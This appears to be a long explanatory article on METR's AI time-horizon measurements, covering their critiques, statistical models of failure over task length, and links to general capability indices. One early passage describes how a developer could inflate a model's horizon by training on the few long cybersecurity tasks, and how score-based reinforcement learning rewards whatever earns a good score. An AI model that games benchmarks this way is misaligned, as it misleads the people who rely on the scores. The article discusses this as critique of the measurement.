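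The shortage of long tasks also makes time horizons easier to inflate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results for tasks of two to four hours rested on six tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore have raised a model's horizon by training it on such contests, without improving it much at anything else. METR's later task sets have more long tasks, which makes this harder.

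### How realistic are the tasks?

Kwa and colleagues checked their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a novel situation or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of the 16, and none had more than eight. The researchers thought writing a good research paper would involve between nine and 15. Agents did worse on messier tasks than human completion time alone would predict, and each extra kind of messiness lowered success by roughly 8%.

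Witkin notes that no model in that test succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. METR responds that success rose about as quickly on the messier half as on the cleaner half. This supports the measured trend in time horizons but not their measured level. The test also did not include anything as messy as an ordinary research project.

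Models may also have seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original set. Eleven of those 35 had solutions on the public web, and ten more had public tasks but no public solutions.

METR acknowledges that benchmarks of this type tend to overestimate AI systems' abilities, even when the tasks are new. If a program can grade a task, a developer can train a model on similar tasks using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a good score. To avoid overestimating models, METR would have to write more realistic tasks than AI companies do, which it says is hard.

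Horizons also vary with the type of work. METR found similar horizons for math and software tasks, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, partly because models interpret images poorly.

Records of AI systems doing real work offer an outside check on measured time horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than forecasts based on METR's chart, and that the gap is growing. By OpenAI's estimate, agents in October 2026 succeeded at 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Putting the middle of each range into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Five months earlier, METR's chart put Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours.

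Much of this gap could come from a difference in whose time is measured. If OpenAI's hours refer to its own researchers, who know the projects, and outsiders would need 5 to 18 times as long, then two hours of the researchers' work equals between 11 and 40 hours on METR's scale. That ratio comes from a handful of issues in one organization's code, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, a short horizon at OpenAI and a long one at METR do not necessarily conflict. The difference in whose time is measured cannot explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

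METR's November update moved closer to realistic work by including tasks that require judgment. Besides designing new evaluations, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. On evaluation design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems inconsistent with the report that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, unless an evaluation can clear the bar without being useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

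## Does the time a task takes people predict whether AI systems can do it?

The time a task takes people predicts AI success on METR's software tasks, except between about two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. On other kinds of work the link is often weak, and AI success rates can differ greatly between tasks that take people equally long.

A time horizon is the human task time at which an AI system's success rate falls to 50%, so it depends on success falling as tasks take people longer. A system whose success did not fall at all would have no horizon. If success falls only slightly, a small improvement can greatly lengthen the horizon. Suppose a system succeeds at 55% of one-hour tasks and 53% of ten-hour tasks. Extending METR's curve gives it a horizon of about 300 hours. If it then improves by two percentage points on both, its horizon rises to about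 3,000 hours.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark if, for more than half of the models, doubling the time a task takes people raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. This threshold corresponds to a slope (β) of 0.25 in METR's formula. On METR's own tasks, β averages about 0.6, so each doubling raises the odds of failure by about 82%.

### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

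Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the link between how long tasks take people and whether AI systems can do them, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's latent difficulty based on which systems solved it.

Their model treats a task's latent difficulty as the sum of three parts: the typical difficulty of tasks that take people the same time, an amount shared by all tasks in the same family, and an amount specific to the task. The first part follows a flexible curve, which can be steep where extra human time makes tasks much harder for AI systems and flat where it doesn't.

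Overall, the link was strong. The researchers tested whether difficulty for AI systems rose with human time at least about as steeply as it would if human time accounted for half the variation in difficulty, and METR's tasks passed. But between two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer were barely harder for AI systems.

A tenfold gain in time horizon can therefore require a small or a large improvement in success rate, depending on where on the scale it occurs, though METR's chart shows both gains at the same height. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ten times the human time normally lowers the log-odds of success by 2, but only by 0.4 on the flat stretch. A system with a three-minute horizon would succeed at 40% of 30-minute tasks, so it would need to gain only ten percentage points to reach a 30-minute horizon. A system with a 30-minute horizon would succeed at only 12% of five-hour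 tasks, so it would need to gain 38 points to reach a five-hour horizon.

The flat stretch mostly affects figures for systems from around the time of GPT-4. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ most from METR's for six systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's published ranges. In their model, a system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a four-minute horizon at any task length. For the strongest systems, the old and new methods give nearly the same curves.

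One possible cause of the flat stretch is the overhead that METR found when it watched recordings of people doing short tasks. If people spend much of a ten-minute task reading instructions, the time they take is a poor measure of how hard the problem is. Another possibility is that 20-minute tasks are easier for AI systems than five-minute ones. The model would still produce a flat stretch, because its curve cannot fall.

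The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timing and relied on an expert's estimate instead. If experts judged a task's length partly by how hard it looked, their estimates could make the link between human time and AI success seem stronger than it is.

Nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond the longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it could flatten again or become steeper. If tasks that take a week were only slightly harder for AI systems than tasks that take a day, horizons would rise sharply after a modest improvement. If they were much harder, the trend could seem to stall while the systems kept improving at the same rate. Forecasts that extend a straight line to a month or a year assume that neither happens.

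### Ordinary work outside software

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the link outside software and covers thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs. The researchers, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started with a US Department of Labor database of what workers do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to keep only the tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786.

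GPT-5 then turned these into concrete examples of about 150 words, each containing all the information needed to do the work. For each example, five models from a pool of 41 wrote answers of no more than 700 words. The models came out between June 2023 and August 2025.

People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The raters also estimated how long the task would take a person. The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

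Raters judged 60% of the answers usable without edits. The success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people. The same analysis of METR's original data gave a slope four times as steep.

In the units of METR's formula, the MIT study's β is about 0.08, far below METR's minimum of 0.25. By that standard, these tasks don't have a meaningful time horizon. Even the highest β among the 22 job families, for personal care and service, was about 0.12.

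The table converts the slopes for several job families into the approximate change from a 60% success rate when a task takes people ten times as long.

| Job family | Answers usable without edits | Average human time | Change with ten times the human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 56% | 20 hours | −7 points |
| Management | 56% | 17 hours | −7 points |
| Education and libraries | 61% | 8 hours | −4 points |
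| Healthcare practitioners | 65% | 4 hours | No clear change |
| Legal | 50% | 10 hours | No clear change |

Legal work had the lowest success rate of any family, but its success rate had no clear relationship with the time tasks take people. Legal work had only 600 ratings, too few to rule out a slope like the one for computer work. The result for healthcare practitioners is firmer because it rests on 5,235 ratings.

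### Why was the slope so shallow?

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why their slope was shallower than METR's. METR's tasks include some that take people only seconds, which almost any recent model can do, but removing the shortest ones hardly changed METR's slope. Errors in the raters' time estimates would make their slope look shallower than it is, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Combining strong and weak models can also flatten a curve, but the curves for individual models were mostly just as shallow.

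The researchers think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer, such as a working program, while many of the MIT tasks are open-ended.

The study's design probably explains part of the gap too. The researchers could not include work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people, and long tasks often involve all of these. Raters who see only the finished text may also miss a bad calculation in a report that reads well, while a program that runs the code and checks the output is more likely to catch a mistake. If longer tasks leave more room for hidden mistakes, ratings would make AI systems look better on them than they are. The 700-word limit could have the opposite effect by hurting answers to long tasks most, although 84% of the answers were under 600 words.

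The shallow slope of success rate against task length makes time horizons a misleading measure of how fast models improve. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% to more than 70%. The implied time horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's long-run trend. The doubling time is proportional to the slope, so if the slope were as steep as in METR's data, the same improvement in the odds of success would give a doubling time of about 11 months.

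Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the success rate itself. They estimate that the share of unusable answers halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Newer models improved by a similar amount on short and long tasks, while larger models beat smaller ones mostly on short tasks.

The slope also affects how people would experience AI progress. If it is steep, AI systems quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. If it is shallow, they improve gradually at tasks of every length, and workers have more warning. The researchers call the first pattern a crashing wave and the second a rising tide. The MIT data support the rising tide for writing and analysis that fits in a few pages, but they provide much less evidence about projects that take weeks.

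### Videos, computer screens and freelance jobs

METR's comparison used existing results from nine benchmarks. On competitive programming problems, human time predicted success even better than on METR's own tasks. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, human time predicted the success of the older GPT-4 Turbo but barely predicted that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that answers most questions correctly has few failures to predict.

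For questions about videos, METR found no clear relationship between the time a task takes people and whether AI systems succeed at it. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but the number means little because accuracy falls so slowly as videos get longer.

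Long videos may contain more irrelevant material, so METR tested whether the amount of relevant footage affects performance. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions that came with a record of how much of the video mattered for the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the model's success rate by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. METR suspects that the number of reasoning steps doesn't grow with the length of the video. For example, a question about two moments in a film may need the same comparison whether they are a minute or an hour apart.

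However, people can skip ahead in a video, so its length can differ from the time they need to answer questions about it. METR had no timings of people answering these questions. The result is a reason not to use the length of the material as a substitute for human time, but it doesn't show that human time itself would be a poor predictor.

The tasks AI systems can complete are much shorter in visual computer use, such as changing a setting by clicking through menus, than in other kinds of work. On OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, people succeeded about 72% of the time and typically took under two minutes, while the best AI systems of the time succeeded a little over 40% of the time, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. By contrast, AI systems could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

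OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicking would make a system fail at two-minute tasks that require almost no reasoning. But METR notes that inaccurate clicking may not explain similar results on WebArena, where systems can work from a web page's underlying code instead of an image.

Physical work can have even shorter horizons. In its January 2026 note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Within each kind of work, tasks that take people longer might still be harder for AI systems, but knowing that a task takes people ten minutes is not enough to predict whether an AI system can do it.

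Price is no better as a substitute. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. METR expected AI systems to do worse on more expensive jobs, which should generally take longer, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with price. This surprised METR because the jobs seemed similar to other realistic software tasks, and in January 2026 METR researcher Thomas Kwa still didn't know why there was no correlation. Prices may reflect urgency or a client's budget as well as hours of work.

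### Tasks inside an AI company

OpenAI's records of its own research come closer to showing how human time relates to success in real work, and they match METR's slope surprisingly well. OpenAI's October success rates were 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks, which gives a slope (β) of about 0.46. The March rates were 23% and 13%, which gives about 0.69. METR's average of 0.6 lies between the two.

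The kind of work mattered more than these differences in length. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for serving models. Agents succeeded at 72% of technical questions but only 29% of tasks that involved building environments to train and test models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

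With a β of 0.6, a drop from 79% to 25% corresponds to making a task about 16 times as long. Monitoring tasks may well be shorter than coding tasks, but length would explain the whole gap only if they were about a sixteenth as long.

Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, which could distort these figures in either direction. They might have handed over only the long tasks that looked easy for an agent, which would make human time seem to matter less. They might also have become better at choosing suitable tasks between March and October, and OpenAI warns that changes in what they delegate could explain part of the improvement. Or they might have delegated harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the improvement.

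Agents' success rates also differ between real work and benchmark tasks that take people the same time. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. As with the 50% horizons, some of that gap probably arises because the sources count different people's time. So success may fall at about the same rate as human time increases in both settings, even though the horizons are very different.

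### Predicting human time from AI results

If the time a task takes people is closely linked to its latent difficulty, researchers could also estimate that time from how well AI systems do on the task. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *BRIDGE* because timing people is slow and expensive.

The method uses a version of item response theory with an extra number for each task:

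logit p = a(θ − b)

Here θ is the AI system's ability and b is the task's latent difficulty, as before. The new number, a, measures how sharply the task separates stronger systems from weaker ones. If a is zero, all systems have the same chance of success, so results on the task provide no information about their ability.

The researchers estimated these numbers from AI results on several benchmarks, then used METR's original 170 tasks to convert difficulty into time. In a linear fit on those tasks, difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Each additional point of difficulty multiplied human time by 2.26. If a task with a difficulty of zero takes people 30 minutes, one with a difficulty of one should take 68 minutes, and one with a difficulty of two about two and a half hours.

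They then applied this conversion to other benchmarks, including real software bugs, machine-learning competitions, cybersecurity challenges and professional work from 44 occupations. People had already sorted the software bugs into rough time ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and the researchers report that their estimates agreed well with these ranges. They also found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate.

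That agreement is weaker support for METR's trend than it seems. BRIDGE uses METR's human times to set its scale, so any systematic error in them would also affect BRIDGE's results.

BRIDGE also assumes that difficulty rises at a constant rate with the logarithm of human time. Liu, Gala and colleagues base this partly on METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. If ability and the logarithm of the horizon both rise steadily over time, they must rise in proportion to each other. But Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changed with human time between two and 30 minutes. In that range, BRIDGE would give similar time estimates for tasks whose actual human times differed by a factor of ten.

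A larger assumption is that the conversion from METR's software tasks works for other kinds of work. A BRIDGE estimate of four hours for a piece of legal work means only that the work is about as hard for AI systems as METR's four-hour tasks. A lawyer might need twenty minutes or two days. The MIT results suggest that such errors could be large, since tasks of very different lengths had similar success rates. AI systems might also fail so often at a task that requires clicking through menus that BRIDGE would rate two minutes of work as hours.

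The method also works only for tasks that some systems can do. On the cybersecurity benchmark, the researchers left out every challenge that no model had solved, because they could not reliably estimate its difficulty. These are the challenges furthest beyond current systems, and researchers still have to time people to find out how long the challenges take.

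## Do AI systems fail long tasks because they are long or because they need more reasoning?

Length alone doesn't explain the failures. When an AI system attempts the same task several times, it usually succeeds every time or fails every time. That would be unlikely if systems failed long tasks only because there was more time for a random slip. But the tasks a system consistently fails may differ from the others in the knowledge, tools and topics they involve as well as the reasoning they require, and METR's data do not separate these causes.

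### The case for length

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses a constant-hazard model to explain why an agent that can do an eight-hour task may fail at a 16-hour one, even though the longer task seems to be just two eight-hour tasks in a row. The model assumes that the chance of a fatal error is the same in every minute of a task, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. An agent that succeeds at half of eight-hour tasks would then succeed at only a quarter of 16-hour tasks, because it has to get through two eight-hour stretches and has an even chance with each.

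Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord describes each agent as having a half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. If h is the half-life and t is the human time, the chance of success is

p = 2^(−t/h)

Each added half-life of task length halves the chance of success. For an 80% chance, the task length is t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32h, where h is the half-life (the 50% horizon), so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

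| Success rate | Share of the half-life | Human time, if the half-life is two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 4 hours |
| 50% | 1 | 2 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 39 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 1 minute 45 seconds |

If an AI system is equally likely to fail in each minute of work, a 60-minute task is as hard as six ten-minute tasks in a row where any failure ruins the whole. Ord found that the resulting curve of success rate against task length fit METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he did not run a formal comparison.

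Counting steps instead of minutes leads to the same place. If a system gets each step wrong with probability ε, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of q is

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, take this formula from work by Sinha and colleagues and use it to explain why horizons grow exponentially. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so an error rate that halves at regular intervals produces a horizon that doubles at regular intervals. Suppose each step takes a person one minute and the error rate halves every seven months:

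| Month | Errors per step | 50% horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 hour 9 minutes | 55% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 2 hours 18 minutes | 74% |
| 14 | 0.25% | 4 hours 37 minutes | 86% |
| 21 | 0.125% | 9 hours 14 minutes | 93% |

The horizon grows eightfold because the system makes mistakes less often, not because it learns to plan further ahead or to consider more things at once.

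The cause of the falling error rate is less clear. Fogelson and colleagues expect errors to fall as developers use more computation for training, but they estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much. Developers have not increased training computation by anywhere near that much every seven months, so most of the trend would have to come from other improvements.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

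The constant-hazard model predicts that 80% horizons should be about three times shorter than 50% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that they were four to six times shorter. Ord thought the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was close enough to the prediction, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

Some 2026 models depart further from a constant failure rate, doing worse on short tasks and better on very long ones than it would predict. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's curves, and the slopes imply gaps of about ten times for Claude Opus 4.6, eight times for GPT-5.2 and seven times for GPT-5.3-Codex.

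The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is a weak test, though, because changing one end of METR's curve also changes the other. When METR (2026) counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Those few failures had widened the gap from roughly fourfold to tenfold.

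Errors in the human times also flatten the curve of success rate against task length. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Its rough correction for this noise lowers leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raises their 80% horizons by about 20%. That would shrink a tenfold gap between the two horizons to about sixfold, though METR can't rule out that the right correction is zero or twice as large.

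The gap also depends on the task set: Zhao's slopes give GPT-5 a gap of about 3.5 times on METR's original tasks and 5.7 times on the newer ones. METR found that its predictions for unseen task families improved when it gave every model the same slope, and therefore the same gap. The especially wide gaps of 2026 may therefore be partly noise, but even a fivefold gap is wider than constant hazard would produce.

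### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

One explanation for the wide gap is that an agent that gets through the early part of a task has understood it and is less likely to fail later. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting Weibull curves, which have an extra parameter for how the risk of failure changes over time. A value of 1 means the risk is constant, and a lower value means it falls. The value was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI systems and about 0.37 for people.

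In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate because of these results. The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve, although the two fit the data about equally well.

But success can fall off in the same way when the risk stays constant within each task, if some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is 68 minutes and its 80% horizon is 14 minutes, a gap of about fivefold, which is close to what METR found. As tasks get longer, the agent fails nearly all the riskier ones, so its remaining successes come from the safer ones and the risk appears to fall.

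In a 2025 footnote, Ord raised the possibility that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, could produce METR's curve. Zhao proved that such a mixture could produce exactly the same curve whenever the curve's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Better curve-fitting therefore can't show whether agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task.

The results for people have the same ambiguity. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If they failed at a constant rate, they would have about a 6% chance of success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better than AI systems at recovering from mistakes. Or METR's group might have included stronger and weaker people, with the stronger ones providing most of the successes on long tasks.

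### The same task, several times

Repeated runs provide better evidence. If an agent had an even chance on a task and METR ran it six times independently, all six runs would have the same outcome only about 3% of the time. Yet GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third.

The pattern holds across METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of the sets of runs would be unanimous (all successes or all failures) if success depended only on how long a task takes humans and each run were independent, but 83% were. The expected share is that high because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for the system attempting them.

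An agent that fails half its attempts through random slips would succeed at least once in six tries 98% of the time, but an agent like GPT-5 would still fail about a third of the tasks near its horizon, no matter how many times it tried.

Errors in the human times would not explain the agreement, even if they were as large as a factor of three. A task that METR lists as two hours might really take 40 minutes or six hours, which would change how often an agent solves it. But an agent with a constant failure rate and a half-life of two hours would solve a 40-minute task in all six attempts only 25% of the time, and fail a six-hour task in all six 45% of the time. Both figures are below the two-thirds of sets that were unanimous.

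Runs might also agree because a fault in the testing software spoiled every run launched at the same time, or because the model wrote nearly the same thing each time. Zhao compared runs that METR launched together with runs it launched at least an hour apart and found no clear sign that those launched together agreed more, although the test could easily have missed a small effect.

Zhao also used repeated runs to test for constant hazard while allowing some tasks to be riskier than others. If the risk within each task is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task with the same risk per minute. The horizon for succeeding four times in a row should then be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites another analysis of METR's data, by Merlet Echavarría, in which the horizon for four successes was only about 2.3 times shorter.

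Taken at face value, this means that the risk of failure rises within a task, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion. Mistakes might compound as an agent works, or tasks might get harder for AI systems faster than they get longer for people. Zhao's estimates also suggest rising risk for all five leading models in METR's original data and for nine of ten in the newer data. But when Zhao kept only the newer tasks on which METR had timed people, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten. The method also assumes that long tasks are no riskier per minute than short ones, which is partly what is in dispute.

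### What makes some tasks impossible for a system?

Missing skills can produce the same success curve as random slips. If every task consists of subtasks drawn from a large pool, and an agent can't do 2% of them, it will succeed at about half of the tasks with 34 subtasks, because 0.98^34 is about 0.5. An agent that slips at random on 2% of its subtasks will have the same success rate. But the agent with missing skills will fail the same tasks every time. It will still fail more often on longer tasks, because they are more likely to include something it can't do.

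An agent that fails a task every time might lack the reasoning the task requires. It might need to consider more linked things at once than it can, or to find a chain of steps that it never finds. But it would also fail every time if it didn't know an obscure file format, couldn't click accurately, misread a vague instruction the same way each time, or was graded by a broken scoring program.

Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model includes a separate term for agreement between runs, because a task's general difficulty and a system's general ability don't fully determine how the system will do on it. One system may solve a problem that an equally strong one can't, which we would expect if specific knowledge and skills matter, but not if performance depended only on a single reasoning ability.

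Other researchers disagree about how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated each task's difficulty for AI systems and found that a sizable share were as hard as typical tasks about 22 times as long. Under Moss's model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty but under a minute for a task picked at random.

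People who work with METR replied that errors in the human times inflate this spread. A statistician among them had built a similar model that separated tasks with measured times from those with estimated times. It gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were much shorter. The apparent spread among tasks of equal length therefore depends partly on how accurately their lengths are known.

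METR's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always solve suggests that skill at particular kinds of work matters a great deal. Opus 4.6 raised the success rate from 0% to 100% on one machine-learning research problem, and from 25% or 50% to between 86% and 100% on three others. A research question from another source stayed at 0%. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the two models' overall time horizons would imply a rise from about 32% to 63% on these eight-hour problems.

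Removing the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 12 hours to a little over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks. METR thinks the high scores are genuine, because the model is especially good at optimization, in which an agent repeatedly changes something and measures whether it improved. That isn't obviously the same as following a longer chain of reasoning, since the agent can see from the measurements when it has gone wrong.

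Kwa and colleagues also read samples of failed runs by older and newer models. The newer models used tools better, adapted to mistakes instead of repeating them, and did better on the parts that needed logic or code. They still struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or required them to seek out information. Because several abilities improved together, a rising time horizon doesn't show which one was responsible.

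### Are long tasks a different kind of task?

*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a 2025 forum post, argues that time is the wrong scale for difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to work out information theory, the mathematics of communication, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be strange to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Tasks can also be hard in different ways, as digging a canal across Mexico by hand would take enormous physical effort, while persuading a leader to end a war takes skill with people. According to the post, a single number is unlikely to capture all these kinds of difficulty or to tell us much about human ability, such as what set Isaac Newton apart.

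The post also objects that METR can only use tasks with known, checkable success criteria. Many important problems are hard because nobody knows in advance what a solution would look like. Since developers can also train models on checkable tasks, progress from one-hour to ten-hour tasks need not carry over to other kinds of problems. The post compares such extrapolation to predicting the date of the moon landing from records of Stone Age canoeing.

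Some replies defended time horizons as an empirical trend that doesn't need a theory, just as researchers rely on the finding that larger models predict text better without a first-principles reason why this should make them better at so many other tasks. One of METR's authors pointed to the paper's tests on messier tasks and other kinds of software work, and the post's author conceded that the post had described those tests too narrowly. But another reader noted that all of these tests used tasks with clear criteria, mostly in software.

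Another reader argued that time does measure reasoning, at least for work that isn't repetitive. An agent planning a longer task has to search through far more possible sequences of steps, so the time a person needs reflects how much searching and planning the task takes. In that case, shoveling is a poor counterexample, because it takes a long time but little planning. The argument depends on people spending most of their time planning, which METR's recordings of short tasks did not show.

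A METR researcher offered a related idea in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*. People naturally break a complex task into several simpler ones. Buying groceries, for example, involves driving to the store, shopping and driving back. If each task consists of about three tasks from the level of planning below, the time a person needs triples with every level. A tenfold increase in horizon would then mean handling about two more levels. Task length would therefore reflect the number of planning levels, but METR has not counted the levels in its tasks.

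### Topics that cluster at one length

*How to game the METR plot* objects that METR's original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range of the best 2025 models' horizons. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning work, so a model's results on them may depend more on its skill in those two subjects than on task length or reasoning.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours and none that take two to four. The post speculates that Anthropic had avoided training it on cybersecurity because such skills can be dangerous, in which case the drop would be due to topic. But with a half-life of 59 minutes and a constant hazard, the model would have about a 12% chance of completing a three-hour task, so it would fail all six of the longer tasks nearly half the time even if topic made no difference.

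The post also recovered the exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy, without looking at which tasks the model had solved. If the trend is the same whether a model solves the short tasks or the long ones, the trend alone can't show that models are getting better at handling length.

In reply, a METR employee fitted the results with a deliberately crude curve and still found exponential growth. The employee attributed this to METR's tasks being spread fairly evenly across doublings of the time humans need, and to models' overall scores rising at a roughly steady rate. Models also consistently do worse on longer tasks. Another reader removed the shortest tasks, and success still fell by about 7.6 percentage points with each doubling of human time, compared with 7.2 points in the full set. The post's author then came to think that the choice of curve probably didn't matter.

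These replies support the trend but don't answer the objection about topics. If many of the tasks just beyond a model's ability are cybersecurity contests, getting better at cybersecurity will lengthen its horizon, whichever curve METR fits.

### What the task records leave out

The run data behind these analyses include each task's family and human time and whether each attempt succeeded. They don't include how many dependent steps a task has or how many linked things the solver must consider at once. If a system always fixes a one-hour bug and always fails to fix a four-hour one, we can't tell from these data whether it failed because the longer fix needs a deeper chain of reasoning or because it involves an unfamiliar library.

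Evaluators could add ratings of depth and breadth, as METR has done for messiness. But ratings alone would not remove the overlap, because tasks with deeper reasoning may tend to take longer and require rarer knowledge. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths.

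## Do test results show reasoning as something separate from general capability?

Test results separate reasoning from general capability only faintly. AI systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on nearly all of them, so a high score on a reasoning test may reflect little more than general capability. Analyses of many benchmarks at once find one dominant common factor and other, much weaker ones. Reasoning separates more clearly from knowledge when each question is rated for what it demands, but an AI model did most of that rating.

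*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard. The benchmarks covered tasks as different as answering science questions, following instructions and providing customer service, but all 66 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

Such correlations can arise even between unrelated traits. Among children aged four to sixteen, the taller ones know more words, because both height and vocabulary grow with age. Language models also improve at many things at once, since newer ones usually have better data, more computation and better training. Even if reasoning and knowledge were as different as height and vocabulary, scores on tests of the two would still rise together from one year to the next.

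### One number for every benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general capability, puts this common improvement on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built it from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible scores, because nobody has run every model on every benchmark. But if models A and B were tested on one benchmark and models B and C on another, A and C can be compared through B's results.

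The method is close to item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so on a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, the formula predicts scores of 31% and 79%. The public index uses an easier-to-read scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

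The index is calculated without using how long tasks take people, yet it tracks METR's time horizons closely. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had a METR horizon and tested it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data to compare. The fitted formula for the horizon is e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes, where C is a model's index score. It gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, close to METR's figures.

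Scores on a mixture of math problems, science questions and image tests can therefore predict the length of software tasks a system can do, which suggests that time horizons mostly reflect general capability. The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because both measures rise steadily with release date and would correlate even if they had little else in common.

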